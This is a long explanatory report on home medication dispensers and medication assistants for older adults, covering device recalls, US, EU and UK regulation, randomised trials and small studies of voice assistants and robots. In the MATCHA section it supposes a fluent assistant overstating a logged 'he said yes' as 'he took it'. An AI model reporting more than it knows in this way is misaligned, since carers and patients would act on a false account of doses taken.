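A recall gives the number of machines that could have a fault, but calculating how often the fault occurs requires the number of faulty releases and the total number of releases. If each of the 12,039 recalled Hero dispensers released medicines twice a day, they made about 24,000 releases daily. The notice is consistent with a fault in one release in a thousand, which would have produced about 24 wrong records a day, and with a fault in one in ten, which would have produced about 2,400.

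The number of recall notices is also a poor measure of a device's safety. BD Pyxis has far more recalls than Hero, but its cabinets are used on wards where trained staff compare stock with records and complain when they don't match. A manufacturer whose customers live alone may hear about very few problems. The lists also repeat themselves. The beudamed list has several entries about fingerprint scanners that can overheat, all with the same April 2026 date and the same wording.

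Reports of individual incidents are sparse as well. FDA has a separate category for home dispensers that a health professional schedules remotely, and FDA's *TPLC* page for it lists one report, from 2024, about a patient with no symptoms. On its own, the low count could mean that these systems are safe, that few people own one or that users don't report faults.

Some of the most harmful errors would never lead to a recall. When a dispenser accurately follows an outdated medicines list, for example, its manufacturer has no defect to correct. These recalls also involve only conventional software. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in a regulated way. Recalls therefore can't yet show how often an assistant built on generative AI gives bad advice about a dose.

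### How US rules classify these products

US device classes go from class I, the lowest risk, to class III, the highest, which is the reverse of the order for recall classes. The Hero recall was a class II recall of a class I device.

FDA regulates reminder apps most lightly. It doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for software that tracks medicines and gives reminders set by the user, or for software that tells patients about interactions between their drugs. A dedicated electronic tabletop reminder is a class I device, which the manufacturer can sell without prior FDA review.

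Home dispensers fall into two groups. The first is the general group for machines that issue pills, which includes Hero's dispenser, and FDA's *Product Classification* puts it in class I. Manufacturers in this group need no clearance before sale and are exempt from most of FDA's manufacturing quality rules, but they must keep records and complaint files. The second group consists of systems that let a health professional set the schedule remotely. These are in class II and need FDA clearance before sale.

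FDA's *Remote Medication Management System* (2007) asks makers of these class II systems for bench tests that simulate three years of use. The machine should identify each medicine, for example from a barcode, and reject any it can't identify. It should verify that it has delivered the dose or else warn the user, keep a complete log, and let the patient get medicines out easily in a power failure. Manufacturers may use other methods that are equally safe. FDA asked for these measures because a software defect could make someone miss a medicine or take the wrong one, which could cause serious injury or death.

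The same reasoning applies to a dispenser that a daughter programs from her phone. Mrs Alder's risk from a double dose of anticoagulant doesn't depend on who typed in the schedule, and a relative is more likely than a pharmacist to mistype it. A class II review might have caught a fault like Hero's, since it covers verified delivery and accurate logs. It might also have missed the fault, which came with a later update, because tests before sale examine an earlier version.

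Software that recommends a dose faces stricter rules. RegDataLab's *NDC — Calculator, Drug Dose Class II* shows that drug dose calculators need clearance, and the recent ones it lists are mostly for insulin. In one recall, FDA reported that an Android app for the Omnipod 5 insulin pump could drop the decimal point if the user typed a dose below one unit without a zero in front. A fraction of a unit could then become several units.

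US law exempts some decision software for health professionals from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software meant for patients or caregivers. FDA might therefore be lenient with a household assistant that mentions an interaction between two of a user's tablets, but probably not with one designed to tell the user to skip tonight's tablet. An assistant could easily say both in the same conversation. General-purpose chatbots are even harder to classify, because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for.

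The FDA hasn't settled how it will treat generative AI. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper and invited comments. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that some of its 26 questions concern AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes a proposal to sort risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An assistant that changed an anticoagulant schedule and released the new dose would rank high on both. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments.

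Separate FDA guidance, finalised in October 2026, covers apps from drug companies. In most cases, the agency will treat what these apps display, including dose reminders, as promotional material for the drug.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force since 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. An independent body has to assess any product above class I before it is sold. Software that only stores or passes on information generally isn't a medical device, so an app that repeats a timetable typed in by the user may well fall outside the regulation. Software that informs treatment decisions starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An assistant that recommended anticoagulant doses would probably belong in one of the top two classes. In December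 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including its rule on software.

Great Britain's regulations date from 2002 and are based on older EU directives, which put much more software in class I than the current EU rules do. The regulator, the MHRA, has set out plans to move riskier software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules.

| Product | United States | EU | Great Britain |
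|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reminder app | FDA doesn't enforce device rules | Often not a medical device | Often not a medical device |
| Dispenser scheduled by the user or family | Class I, no review before sale | Usually class I | Usually class I |
| Dispenser scheduled remotely by a clinician | Class II, clearance before sale | No separate category; depends on the software | No separate category; depends on the software |
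| Software that recommends doses to patients | Regulated as a device; dose calculators are class II | Class IIa or higher | Often class I under the older rules |

### Who must report a fault

In all three places, the manufacturer has the main duty to report, even for low-risk devices. A US manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, which arguably includes a dispenser offering a second dose of an anticoagulant. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. FDA lets manufacturers report some malfunctions of pill dispensers and electronic reminders in quarterly summaries. It does not enforce the reporting duty for makers of reminder apps under the lenient policy.

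EU manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Great Britain has had similar deadlines since June 2025.

US hospitals and nursing homes have their own reporting duties, but private households in the US and Europe have none. Anyone can report a fault voluntarily, in Britain through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. A manufacturer usually learns of a fault at home only if a customer complains or its own data reveal one. If Mrs Alder took two sets of tablets and had a nosebleed that evening, she might not connect it with the dispenser. A doctor might not ask how many tablets she had taken, because nosebleeds are not unusual in an 82-year-old on an anticoagulant.

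## Randomised trials of pill organisers and home dispensers

If someone who uses a dispenser has a nosebleed, nobody can be sure whether the device had anything to do with it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the device to people by chance, then compare how often nosebleeds, falls or missed doses occur in each group. With enough people, they can detect a harm that no single patient or doctor would have attributed to the device.

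Three trials of motorised dispensers are the most relevant, although none of the devices used AI. Arain, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested a dispenser in Calgary, Canada, in *Medication adherence support of an in-home electronic medication dispensing system*. Hannink, ter Brake and colleagues (2019) tested another with Dutch patients who had Parkinson's disease, in *A randomized controlled efficacy study of the Medido medication dispenser*. In the third trial, the US nursing researcher Karen Marek and her team compared a dispenser with a simple weekly pillbox, and nurses visited both groups. O'Brien (2014) describes how that trial worked in *Factors Associated with Medication Adherence In Frail Urban Older Adults*.

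| | Calgary | Medido | US nurse trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50, aged 50 or over, taking at least five oral medicines | 111, with Parkinson's, taking medicines at least four times a day | 414, aged 60 or over, with difficulty managing medicines after a spell of home health care |
| Comparison | Dispenser, or the person's own method | Dispenser, or usual care | Nurse and dispenser, nurse and pillbox, or usual care |
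| Length | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Adherence | 98.4% with the dispenser, 91.2% without | Not measured | Measured only in the two nurse groups |
| Health | Self-rated only, no significant difference at six months | No significant difference in disability | Better with a nurse, no further gain from the dispenser |

### Adherence in the Calgary trial

The Calgary dispenser held pouches that a pharmacy had packed and labelled, one for each time of day. An alarm grew louder until the user took the pouch out, and the pharmacy could follow the record remotely. Most people in the control group kept using blister packs or pill organisers, so the trial partly compared the dispenser with simpler aids.

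Participants took medicines about three times a day, so the recorded averages work out to roughly one missed dose every three weeks with the dispenser and nearly two a week without it. But the researchers measured missed doses differently in the two groups. The dispenser counted a dose as taken if the user removed the pouch within two hours of the set time. People in the control group marked each missed dose with an X on a paper calendar, which they posted back every month.

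Both methods can undercount missed doses. Someone could take out a pouch and leave it on the kitchen table, and someone who forgot her tablets could easily forget to mark the X too. Late doses were also counted more strictly with the dispenser, because a pouch removed after three hours scored zero, while a control participant who was three hours late may have marked nothing. It is hard to say which group these differences favoured, so the seven-point gap is only a rough estimate.

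The gap also shrank as recorded adherence in the control group rose from 84.9% in the first week to 92.6% in the last. From week 15 onwards, the weekly differences were no longer statistically significant. Arain and colleagues suggest that filling in the calendar made people more aware of their medicines. If so, the paper calendar achieved a good part of what the dispenser did. The loss of significance could also be partly due to dropout, since a third of each group left the trial, which made any remaining difference harder to detect.

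The evidence about health is limited. People with the dispenser rated their health higher at six months than at the start, but their ratings didn't differ significantly from the control group's. They also knew which group they were in, which could have affected their ratings.

### The Medido trial in Parkinson's disease

Timing matters more in Parkinson's disease than in most conditions, because stiffness and slowness can return as a dose wears off. All the patients in this trial had such fluctuations. Hannink and colleagues asked how well patients managed everyday activities, on a scale from 0 to 100. They didn't try to measure adherence, because they couldn't check whether people swallowed what the machine dispensed.

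After six months, the dispenser group gained about 3 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 5.6 points worse to 11.6 points better). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 4 points, which they considered large enough to matter to patients, so the result neither establishes nor rules out a useful benefit. On a separate questionnaire about quality of life with Parkinson's, the dispenser group worsened by 1 point more than the control group, a small but statistically significant difference.

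Patients with more advanced disease seemed to do much better, with a relative gain of 14.7 points. I would be cautious about this.

The figure comes from only 39 people and was the one significant result among eight subgroups. Even if the dispenser had no effect, eight independent comparisons would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result. The advanced patients who received dispensers also started 18 points below those who didn't, which left them more room to improve.

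The researchers excluded from the analysis 19 people assigned to the dispenser who never started using it, about a third of that group, and five people in the control group who missed their first visit. These exclusions may have undone some of the balance that randomisation provides, because the people who never started using the dispenser may have differed from those who did.

*Effect of Pillbox Organizers with Alarms on Adherence to Pharmacotherapy* involved 40 people with Parkinson's disease who were already missing doses. Adherence improved with an alarmed pillbox, and after four weeks so did movement and quality of life. Patients were only "pseudorandomised", so this is weaker evidence than a properly randomised trial. Selecting patients who were already missing doses probably made an improvement more likely.

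### Does a machine add anything to a pillbox and a nurse?

Marek's trial comes closest to answering this. Her team recruited people leaving three home health agencies in a Midwestern city. Half of these people weren't taking their medicines correctly at the start. In both nurse groups, a nurse visited at least every two weeks and whenever the medicines changed. In one group, the nurse filled a weekly pillbox and counted the doses left over. The other group had an MD.2 dispenser, which phoned the nurse when someone missed a dose.

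Marek, interviewed for *Home Based Nurse Care Coordination Improved Outcomes and Reduced Costs* (2014), reported that people with a nurse did better than those in usual care on depression, daily functioning, cognition and quality of life. Adding the dispenser didn't improve clinical outcomes further, and it cost more than the pillbox. *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults* (Salmensuu, Hyttinen-Huotari and colleagues, 2025) notes that quality of life was slightly better with the dispenser, but not significantly.

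With the MD.2, the nurse learned of a missed dose by phone, while with the pillbox she might not find out for two weeks. The earlier notice made no measurable difference to health, which is discouraging for automatic alerts. This may be because most single missed doses do little harm and a nurse who visits every fortnight will notice a pattern soon enough.

The savings are less certain than the health results. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid $447 a month less in the pillbox group than in usual care. After subtracting $151 for the nursing, Marek estimated the net saving at $296 a month, or $3,552 a year. However, the difference in Medicare costs had a p-value of 0.11, which means a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine if the programme saved nothing.

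The trial also had no group that used the dispenser without a nurse, which is how many families would use a household assistant. It shows that a dispenser adds little when a nurse is visiting. A dispenser might add more for someone who has no help, but that person would still lack the nurse's main contributions, which were asking why a dose was still in the box and coming back when a prescription changed. An automated schedule is most likely to be wrong after such a change.

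### The UK pill organiser trial

The clearest warning about harm comes from a trial of plain plastic organisers. In *The feasibility of determining the effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of medication organisation devices*, Bhattacharya, Aldus and Barton (2016) explored how to run a large trial in people aged 75 or over. They worked with six GP practices in Norfolk, England, and hoped to end up with 120 participants but got only 25.

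Most of the losses occurred because the researchers were selecting people whom an organiser might help. Of the 288 people who returned a questionnaire, 102 already used an organiser, and others had their own systems, using shot glasses or ice cube trays. Researchers visited the 80 people who remained eligible, gave them a fresh supply of medicines and returned three weeks later to count the tablets. They obtained counts for 76 people, and the 41 who had taken everything left the study. The other 35 had missed some tablets, unintentionally as far as the researchers could tell.

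After further withdrawals, the researchers randomised 29 people, and 25 started the eight-week trial. Thirteen received pharmacy-filled organisers and twelve received their medicines in ordinary packs. Within each group, some got weekly supplies and others got monthly ones, to test whether supply frequency mattered.

The researchers had planned to record adherence electronically but couldn't find a suitable system, so they counted the tablets left in returned packaging. They had usable counts for 22 people, 14 of whom had taken every tablet. Adherence was close to perfect with and without organisers, and frequency of supply made no detectable difference either.

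Five of the 13 people with organisers had an adverse event, compared with none of the 12 in usual care. The events were one episode of low blood sugar, one case of temporary physical incapacity and three falls, which the trial report links to hip fracture. Two of the five went into hospital, and one of them died.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a lopsided split if organisers made no difference. In that case, the five affected people would be a random five out of the 25, and there are 53,130 ways to choose five people from 25. In 1,287 of them, all five come from the 13 organiser users. In another 792, all five come from the 12 people in usual care. A two-sided test counts both, because the opposite result would have been just as surprising:

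1287/53130 + 792/53130 = 0.024 + 0.015 = 0.039

Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. That is below the conventional 5% threshold, but if one person in usual care had also fallen, the p-value would have been 0.16.

The test also assumes that the event count is accurate. The trial had no formal process for recording adverse events, and everyone involved knew who had an organiser. If someone in the usual-care group fell and nobody told the researchers, the calculation would omit that fall.

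### When taking every tablet is too much

According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pill organisers could put older patients at risk of adverse events*, Bhattacharya and her colleagues favoured the explanation that doctors may have raised doses while patients were missing tablets, making the doses too strong once the patients used an organiser and took every tablet.

The size of the jump depends on how much the person was missing. Someone who goes from taking a fraction *a* of her tablets to taking all of them multiplies her intake by 1/*a*. Suppose Mrs Alder has been taking her blood pressure tablet every other day. Her GP finds her pressure too high and raises the dose from 5 mg to 10 mg. She still takes it every other day, so she averages 5 mg a day, and her next reading is good. Her son then buys a dispenser, and within a week she is taking 10 mg every day, double her previous intake,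 although her prescription hasn't changed and the dispenser's log shows no missed doses. If she had been taking 90% of her tablets, the same switch would have raised her intake by only 11%, and at 98% by 2%.

The falls and low blood sugar in Norfolk fit this account reasonably well, since too much blood pressure or diabetes medicine can cause them. But the adherence figures fit poorly, because everyone in the trial had been missing tablets, and by the researchers' counts both groups then took nearly all of them. Intake should therefore have risen in both groups, and both should have had falls.

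The explanation could still hold if the usual-care counts were wrong. Some people in that group returned packs for only some of their medicines, some sent back boxes without the blister strips, and two returned no strips. Pharmacies may have thrown other packs away. If the missing packs still contained tablets, adherence in usual care was lower than it looked, and only the organiser users had a real jump in intake. That is plausible, but the missing packs can't be counted now.

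The loose entry rule is another difficulty. Anyone who had taken fewer tablets than expected over three weeks qualified, so the trial could include a person who had missed a single tablet and whose intake could hardly have risen. A proper test would need each patient's adherence before the switch, any recent dose increases, and blood pressure and blood sugar readings before and after. The mechanism is pharmacologically sound, and the Norfolk result is a reason to look for it in larger trials, but that result provides very little information about how often such harm occurs.

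Salmensuu and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of dispensers, counting pharmacy-filled cards and boxes as dispensers. They found no strong evidence of benefit for any outcome, but moderate evidence that these aids lower blood pressure and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. Most of that evidence came from cards and boxes rather than machines. This suggests that better packaging can lead people to take enough extra medicine to lower their blood pressure and blood sugar. Lower blood pressure helps people whose pressure was too high, but it could cause others to faint.

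The review also covers a trial by Mertens and colleagues (2020), who gave machine-packed sachets to patients taking vitamin K antagonists, an older type of anticoagulant that includes warfarin. If a sudden rise in adherence were generally dangerous, these patients should have been among the first harmed. Instead, the patients spent more time with their clotting in the target range and less time below it, with no significant change in time above it or in bleeding. Doctors routinely test the blood of people on these drugs and adjust the dose, which may be why the better adherence did no detectable harm. People taking newer anticoagulants or sleeping pills don't usually have such regular tests.

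For the same reason, Bhattacharya suggests reviewing the doses of drugs with a high risk of dose-related harm before someone starts using an organiser, and monitoring the person afterwards. Her examples are drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, blood clotting and epilepsy. The advice applies at least as much to a home dispenser, which may raise adherence faster and can be bought by a family without telling the GP.

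The Norfolk researchers' preparations would also be worth copying. A three-week tablet count before the switch would show the GP how much the person's intake is likely to jump. The researchers also sealed each person's old medicines in labelled bags so that nobody would take them alongside the new supply. Some people had large stocks, including one with seven unopened boxes of codeine.

Two pharmacists who commented on the trial questioned whether so many people need organisers. Theo Raynor of the University of Leeds told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the NHS spent about £23 million a year on them despite the lack of evidence. "If these were medicines, we simply wouldn't be using them," he said. He would first try to cut the number of medicines, simplify the timetable or print a reminder chart. Lelly Oboh, a consultant pharmacist, said some care providers refuse to give medicines from anything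 except an organiser, particularly after a hospital stay. People may then be switched to organisers for the provider's convenience, without anyone asking whether they had been missing doses.

### Who was missing from the trials

Many trials recruit people who have little room to improve. *Enhancing Medication Adherence in Older Adults*, a review of 128 studies, reports that most found better adherence but lists high starting adherence as one factor that limited the results. High starting adherence would also limit harm from increased intake, such as falls. In Calgary, adherence averaged 91% in the control group and 98% in the dispenser group. Going from 91% to 98% raises a person's intake by about 8%, which is unlikely to make many people fall. Someone who goes from 50% to 98% almost doubles their intake, but trials that mostly enrol careful patients will include few such people.

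People with significant cognitive impairment are largely absent from these trials. The Calgary researchers excluded anyone with moderate or severe impairment, because such patients might not be able to consent or to operate the machine safely. The Norfolk participants also had to be able to consent, and none of those randomised had significant impairment. Hannink and colleagues excluded patients who couldn't take their own medicines or couldn't see and hear the dispenser's signals. Marek's trial included people with mild impairment, so its results are the most relevant to someone like Mrs Alder. The trials offer almost no guidance for people with moderate dementia, although that may be the stage when a worried family thinks of buying a dispenser.

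The Norfolk researchers also tried to exclude people who were skipping medicines on purpose. Their questionnaire had eight statements on topics such as side effects, addiction and needing a break from treatment, and they excluded anyone who strongly agreed with three or more. Only two people met that threshold, while 71 strongly agreed with one statement. The trial therefore probably included some people with real doubts about their tablets, but few who had firmly decided against them. Whether a device should press such people to take their tablets is an ethical question that can't be settled with adherence figures.

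Staff at the Calgary clinic judged 643 patients suitable and posted 517 invitations, but only 50 people entered the trial. Those who declined gave reasons such as fear of the technology, having no trouble with their medicines, not wanting to change pharmacy and the fee for keeping the dispenser afterwards. Salmensuu and colleagues mention another trial in which six participants left early because they felt overly monitored by an electronic dispenser that tracked their doses. Results from willing users may be a poor guide to what happens when a relative installs a dispenser for someone who didn't ask for one.

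### The ADHERE trial

ADHERE, a larger British trial run by the University of Bedfordshire, should answer some of these questions. It compares six months with an automatic dispenser against usual care. According to its protocol, *Assessing the impact of automated devices for enhancing health* (2026), the researchers planned to recruit 144 people through eight community pharmacies and to send text message reminders to those with the dispenser. They also planned to study how the devices fit into a pharmacy's daily work.

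The trial's entry in the public ISRCTN registry, *Using automatic medication dispensers to improve medication adherence for older adults* (2025), identifies the device as the Pivotell Advance. Participants must have physical or memory-related difficulty with their medicines, report low adherence, or have tried aids such as pillboxes without success. These criteria should reduce the ceiling effect found in earlier trials. Software balances the two groups by age, gender and whether the main difficulty is physical or memory-related, so the researchers may be able to say who benefits most.

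In November 2025 the researchers lowered the minimum age from 65 to 50, so the results will be a little less specific to older people. They exclude people whose carer gives them their medicines, who take medicines more than four times a day, or who take a variable-dose drug such as warfarin. Mrs Alder could probably take part if her anticoagulant is one of the newer, fixed-dose drugs.

The main outcomes are self-reported adherence and adherence calculated from pharmacy refills, measured at the start and after three and six months. Using the same measures in both groups is an improvement on the Calgary design. However, refill records show only that someone collected the tablets, not that she took them. If a pharmacy refills dispensers on a fixed schedule, the records could suggest excellent adherence for a person who misses half her doses.

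The registered outcomes also include quality of life and use of health services, but not falls, low blood sugar or other adverse events. Data on health service use would show a broken hip but could easily miss a dizzy spell. *Assessing Older Adults' Adherence to Appropriate Polypharmacy* lists adverse events and side effects among the core outcomes for trials of ways to improve older people's adherence. The Norfolk result is a particular reason to record them here.

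Even with careful recording, a trial of 144 people is too small to establish whether the dispenser causes harm. If none of about 72 dispenser users had a serious fall, the true risk over six months could still be as high as 4%. To detect a rise in the share of people who fall from, for example, 10% to 15% with the usual 80% power, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group.

The researchers planned to finish recruiting in February 2026 and to complete the trial by 31 August 2026. The registry entry, last edited in November 2025, still lists the trial as recruiting and has no results.

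## AI assistants and robots tried with older adults

The randomised trials tested dispensers that follow a fixed schedule. Researchers have also tried devices that hold a conversation, recognise a face or lead someone to their medicine, but in much smaller studies. These studies mostly test whether people can use the device and whether they like it. None of the completed studies described here independently checked whether participants swallowed their medicine.

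### A spoken check-in at home

The longest of these home studies, *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025), analysed 20 weeks of conversations in seven homes using MATCHA, a medication program for the Google Home smart speaker. Each home had a carer (six spouses and one daughter) and an older adult with mild cognitive impairment, a stage between ordinary age-related forgetfulness and dementia. All seven pairs already used the speaker for other things and had joined the workshops that shaped MATCHA, so they were probably more at ease with it than most people their age.

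At set times the speaker greeted the person by name, announced that a medicine was due and asked whether they had taken it. The conversation then followed one of six paths:

- **"Yes."** MATCHA acknowledged the answer and stopped.
- **"No."** It helped the person choose a time for another check-in.
- **"I'm taking it now."** It acknowledged this and stopped. The researchers added this path after the first four weeks, having seen how people actually replied.
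- **"I don't remember."** It suggested looking in the pillbox and then followed up.
- **"Let me check the pillbox."** It waited for an answer.
- **Anything else.** Google's standard assistant took over, with its stock replies.

MATCHA had no sensor in the pillbox, so it relied on what people told it. "I'm taking it now" is weaker evidence than "yes", because the conversation ended before the person had taken anything. If people didn't remember, MATCHA suggested that they look in the pillbox. This is the best part of the design, because they could see whether that day's compartment was empty without relying on memory. But it didn't help someone who wrongly but confidently remembered taking her tablets, because MATCHA didn't suggest looking if she answered "yes".

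A single "yes" could also cover several tablets. One wife said her husband sometimes took one pill and left another in the pillbox.

Mathur and colleagues counted 844 exchanges between a person and the speaker. In 324 of them (38%), the conversation broke down, meaning the reply didn't fit what the person expected or needed. Of these breakdowns, 207 happened on the "anything else" path. One carer said the speaker worked as long as she and her husband answered yes or no, but failed when she asked for a later reminder or asked whether he had taken his morning medicines.

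Carers often had to step in when a conversation with the speaker went wrong. One carer liked having the speaker but described it as "another thing I have to manage", even though it was meant to lighten her work.

The number of interactions is rather low. Together, the seven older adults took medicines 17 times a day, or 2,380 times over 20 weeks. If the speaker checked in every time, most check-ins produced no usable exchange, even though Mathur and colleagues report that engagement rose steadily. Some people may have taken their tablets before the prompt or been out of the room. Researchers can't tell these cases from missed doses using the conversation logs.

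After the first four weeks, participants gave MATCHA 85.4 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, on which about 68 is average. People can evidently like a system and find it easy to use even when more than a third of their exchanges with it go wrong. This matters for the other devices in this section, because a usability score is the main result for most of them.

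### Which failures a newer assistant would remove

The MATCHA researchers published their first results in 2022. The program follows fixed paths and predates today's language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The table lists the four types of breakdown they found, with a judgement about each. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many exchanges failed in more than one way.

| Type of breakdown | Share of the 324 | Example | Would a current language model fix it? |
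|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier exchanges | 68% | A carer asks whether her husband took his morning medicines and gets an error message | Only with a stored log, which would still hold only what people reported |
| Explanations | 43% | A man thinks he has taken his tablets and asks why the speaker is asking; it repeats the question | Partly; it could give the schedule and his last answer |
| Wording | 39% | A man asks whether he has taken his heart pill and hears that he should try again | Mostly |
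| Flow of conversation | 21% | A man says he probably has and will check with his wife; the speaker offers to set a reminder | Mostly |

The last example is the most dangerous of the four, because the later reminder could lead to a double dose. A current model would very likely interpret "probably, let me check" correctly and wait.

Memory is harder to fix. Suppose a carer asks whether her husband took his blood pressure pill this morning. An assistant with a log could reply that he said yes at 8:05, but it couldn't properly say that he took the pill. If the check-in had asked only about "your medication", it couldn't say which pills he meant either. MATCHA's stock reply, that it didn't know how to help, was irritating but safe. A fluent assistant that turned "he said yes" into "yes, he took it" would please the carer more but could do more harm. Mathur and colleagues warn that language models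 can invent answers and encourage too much trust.

They also argue that the system needs both recall and an understanding of why someone is asking. For example, one carer who asked about the pillbox sometimes wanted to know whether the morning tablets were gone and sometimes what was left for the evening.

Users also need to be able to correct the log. MATCHA's users couldn't change an answer once they had given it. If Mrs Alder says at eight that she has taken her tablets, then finds them beside the phone at nine, an assistant that she can't correct would tell her son all day that she had taken them. It would be safer to keep both statements with their times, so that her son could see the change.

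One carer asked the speaker to move the daily reminder an hour later, but it changed only that day's reminder. A newer assistant would presumably keep such a change, but it would also keep a mistaken one, such as a later time for a Parkinson's tablet that the person needs at a fixed hour.

In *Voice Assistants for Health Self-Management*, Mahmood, Cao and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to an Amazon Alexa speaker. The assistant explained the summary that American patients often receive after seeing a doctor, answered questions about it, and then set reminders to fit the person's day. The researchers designed it with older adults through 17 interviews and three workshops, then tried it with five people in their homes.

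The conversation went far more smoothly than MATCHA's. The assistant answered 13 of the 14 questions people asked and didn't pick up the other one. It set reminders for 29 of 30 medicines, grouping them into one to three reminders a day for each person. The medicine it missed belonged to the woman with the longest list, 15 medicines, who is the kind of person most likely to overlook a gap. The mean usability score was 85. The same woman gave the lowest score, 62.5, explaining that she didn't feel she needed reminders.

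Each person used the assistant once, for about an hour, with a researcher present, and three of the five had helped to design it. The researchers recorded whether it answered questions, which is a lower standard than having a pharmacist check the answers. They also didn't test the risky step of reading a doctor's summary from a user's photo, as the finished product would. Instead, people wrote their conditions and medicines on a form, and the model produced a tidy summary from that, so the study can't show how often the assistant would misread a real document.

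Mahmood and colleagues left out dose tracking because they couldn't test it in one session, so they didn't encounter MATCHA's most common failure, which was failing to detect whether someone had taken a pill. In the workshops, some people preferred to report their own doses, while others wanted a pillbox that could sense when nobody had touched it. One man suggested that the assistant should detect when a person kept asking whether they had taken something, since this could be a sign of decline.

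When a user wanted a reminder at 11 a.m. for a medicine that the doctor had ordered for early morning, the assistant pointed out the conflict and offered to keep the earlier time, but let the user choose. Workshop participants appreciated having the final say. For many medicines a late reminder does little harm, and people might switch off an assistant that didn't let them change the time. But for a drug that depends on exact timing, a warning that the user can dismiss in one word seems to offer little protection unless the pharmacist also hears about the change.

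### Robots that guide and remind

In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, to remind people to take their medicine and, unlike a speaker, to help them find it. Their approach comes from occupational therapy, where therapists give the least help that will let a patient finish a task. The robot is meant to start with a spoken reminder, add pointing if that isn't enough, and finally lead the person to the medicine and talk them through each step.

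To find a bottle, the robot drives to places the researchers have marked on a map of the room, turns its head and runs each camera image through object-recognition software. It uses a depth camera to locate the bottle, then points at it. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, for conversation.

The researchers tested the robot on 12 healthy adults in a university laboratory. Nine were in their twenties and three were between 30 and 60. None had dementia, and the researchers describe the test as a way to find problems before involving more vulnerable people. Each participant twice searched a cluttered room for an empty pill bottle and opened its cap. During the first search, the robot gave spoken hints only when asked. During the second, after a 15-minute break and with the bottle in a new place, the robot led the way.

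| | Spoken hints on request | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find the bottle | 91.8 seconds | 29.7 seconds |
| Exchanges with the robot | 3 | 5.5 |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 20.2 | 13.9 |

The search was about three times as fast with guidance. Some of that gain may come from practice, because everyone did the guided search second and already knew the room and the task. The researchers had also marked the likely places on the robot's map, which helped. In a real home, the missing bottle may be somewhere unmarked, such as a coat pocket.

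The study compared two fixed levels of help, so it also didn't test the main idea, that the robot could detect when someone needed more help and hold back when they didn't. Participants wore eye trackers that might one day reveal confusion, but the robot didn't use the data. The extra exchanges, which Gangaraju and colleagues treat as a sign of engagement, could equally reflect the extra steps in the guided task, which included pressing a button before speaking. Several of these young, healthy adults found the recording buttons confusing, and participants complained of slow responses. Both problems would probably be worse for someone with dementia.

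ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press report updated in June, describes a different kind of robot, used at home by Brian and Brenda Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They couldn't find enough paid carers, so she wrote to a robotics professor at the nearby University of New Hampshire (UNH) to ask about robotic dogs. They got Stretch 4 instead, a wheeled machine that people have likened to a coat rack. It comes out of the hallway several times a day to prompt Brian to eat, drink, exercise or take his medicines.

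The story shows that a robot can work in an ordinary apartment and that one couple finds it useful. It is slight evidence about medicines, because both of them are 59, she is there to notice mistakes, and the story gives no count of doses taken or missed. The couple also sought out the technology and have a university's support, so they may get on with it better than most.

The university has continued testing in homes. UNH (2026) reported in September that the robot was helping participants to stay in their own homes. In an earlier UNH account, one participant asked for a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for walks but later found it intrusive. A study lasting an hour will not show whether people tire of reminders they chose themselves.

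In October 2026, UTMB, a medical university in Texas, was recruiting older adults for a home study of ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot that gives reminders and asks users how they are (UTMB, 2026).

### A dispenser that films the dose

The HiDO HomeCare System goes further than these assistants by controlling access to the tablets. Basapur tested it with people who had mild cognitive impairment or early dementia, a group that most dispenser trials left out. Chips in the caps of the medicine bottles store the dose and schedule for up to 90 days, so nobody at home has to type them in. The device reminds the user, unlocks only when it recognises the user's face, and films each dose. Its designers hope that taking medicines this way will become a habit, because Alzheimer's disease often spares memory for habits after it has damaged memory for events.

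The chips should prevent typing mistakes, but someone still has to update the device if a doctor changes a dose during the 90 days.

Thirty-five pairs of patients and carers tried the system at a Chicago hospital, not at home. Staff demonstrated it first, and patients could ask their carers for help. The device released vitamin C tablets, which the participants pretended to take. All 35 pairs got a tablet out at least once, and the first attempt took an average of 1 minute 41 seconds. Two people had critical errors, which the researchers defined as errors that stopped the device from dispensing correctly or at all. Eleven people made 17 minor errors in total.

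The reported times cover 62 releases. Even if all of them had been perfect, that would show only that the error rate was probably below about 5%. At a 5% error rate, someone taking two sets of tablets a day would face a mistake every ten days on average.

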